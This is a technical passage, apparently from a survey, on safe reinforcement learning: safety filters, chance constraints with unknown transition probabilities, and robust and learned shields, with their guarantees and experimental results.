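The filter must also be exact, because one that is too strict may block the best safe policy and one that is too lax may let failures through. Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings. The car had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything.

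One filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two standard learning algorithms had without a filter. The other filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could stop. It had no violations in five training runs per task, and the final policies performed at least as well as those of the unfiltered algorithms. This check needs a simulator and a known safe state, such as standing still.

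### When the probabilities are unknown

The budget method and the shields of Heck and colleagues need the transition probabilities, which a learner often does not have. One option is to learn under a chance constraint, without a shield.

Shen and colleagues studied this for a constraint on the next T steps from every safe state. In a 2024 paper, they proved that some optimal stationary policy chooses randomly between two actions in each state, with probabilities that are not necessarily equal. As with the trade-off curve, the best mixture lies on the edge of the achievable region, so two actions are enough. They trained such policies with an existing algorithm that limits expected costs. The theorem describes the best policy and gives no guarantee for training.

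Lu and Yi give a guarantee for the trained policy. Their constraint bounds the probability that the discounted cost exceeds a limit. The method adds the remaining cost allowance and the time step to the state, so that a backward recursion can compute this probability. It first samples next states from a simulator for every state-action pair. Each step of the recursion then uses the worst transition probabilities consistent with these samples.

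Because this covers all policies at once, the learner can choose the policy that looks best without new samples to check it. At a chosen confidence level, the returned policy meets the true constraint and performs nearly as well as the best policy that meets it with margin ρ. If no policy passes the check, the method reports the problem as unresolved.

The number of samples per pair grows with 1/((1 − γ)ρ²), among other terms. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of one percentage point, this term is a million, before constants and logarithms. Lu and Yi also proved that no method can do substantially better. The theorem assumes that each action has few possible next states and that a solver can handle the planning problem, however long that takes.

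The constraint can also express safety up to a deadline. If the cost is 1 per step outside C, violations are permanent, the cost limit is 1 and γ = 0.99, a run exceeds the limit exactly when it leaves C by step 458. The guarantee does not cover the sampling itself, which would include dangerous actions on a real machine.

A second approach learns the probabilities first and then builds a shield. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) combines the risk budget with the interval models described earlier. The next budget must, on average, stay within the current one even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. In the earlier example with uncertain probabilities for returning and recovering, the drone's minimum risk at the site rises from 2.2% to 4.2%. With a budget of 5%, it can make 8 inspections instead of 29.

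If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the policy is safe both while it learns the task and afterwards. In the experiments, the intervals do so with 95% confidence. They come from samples drawn beforehand in a simulator, between 10 and 20,000 for each pair of state and action. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Simple estimates of the probabilities always produced a shield, but it often broke the limit when data were scarce. The reported safety rates come from only 15 test runs per configuration, repeated with three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments.

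*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model. It replaces the minimum risks with a neural network's estimate of the lowest expected cost from each state and action. This gives a bound on the expected discounted cost that holds throughout training but weakens as the network's error grows. As explained earlier, a limit on expected discounted cost is not a limit on the probability of ever failing.

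Brorholt and colleagues learn the shield while the agent trains. The designer needs to know which transitions are possible but doesn't need to know their probabilities. Every 1,000 runs, the method updates its probability intervals from the agent's experience and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if the worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

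With little data, such a shield cannot tell dangerous actions from unfamiliar ones, so it may block harmless actions and keep the agent from learning about them. The agent therefore takes a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it.

This gives no firm guarantee during training, and the final policy has none either, because the shield uses a threshold and ignores past risk. In a task where the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well, the final policy failed in about 4% of runs, compared with 99.2% without a shield. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, it failed in 8.3% of runs, above the 5% threshold. The shield had enough data on some routes to rate them as fairly safe, and it kept the agent on them even though unexplored routes may have been safer.
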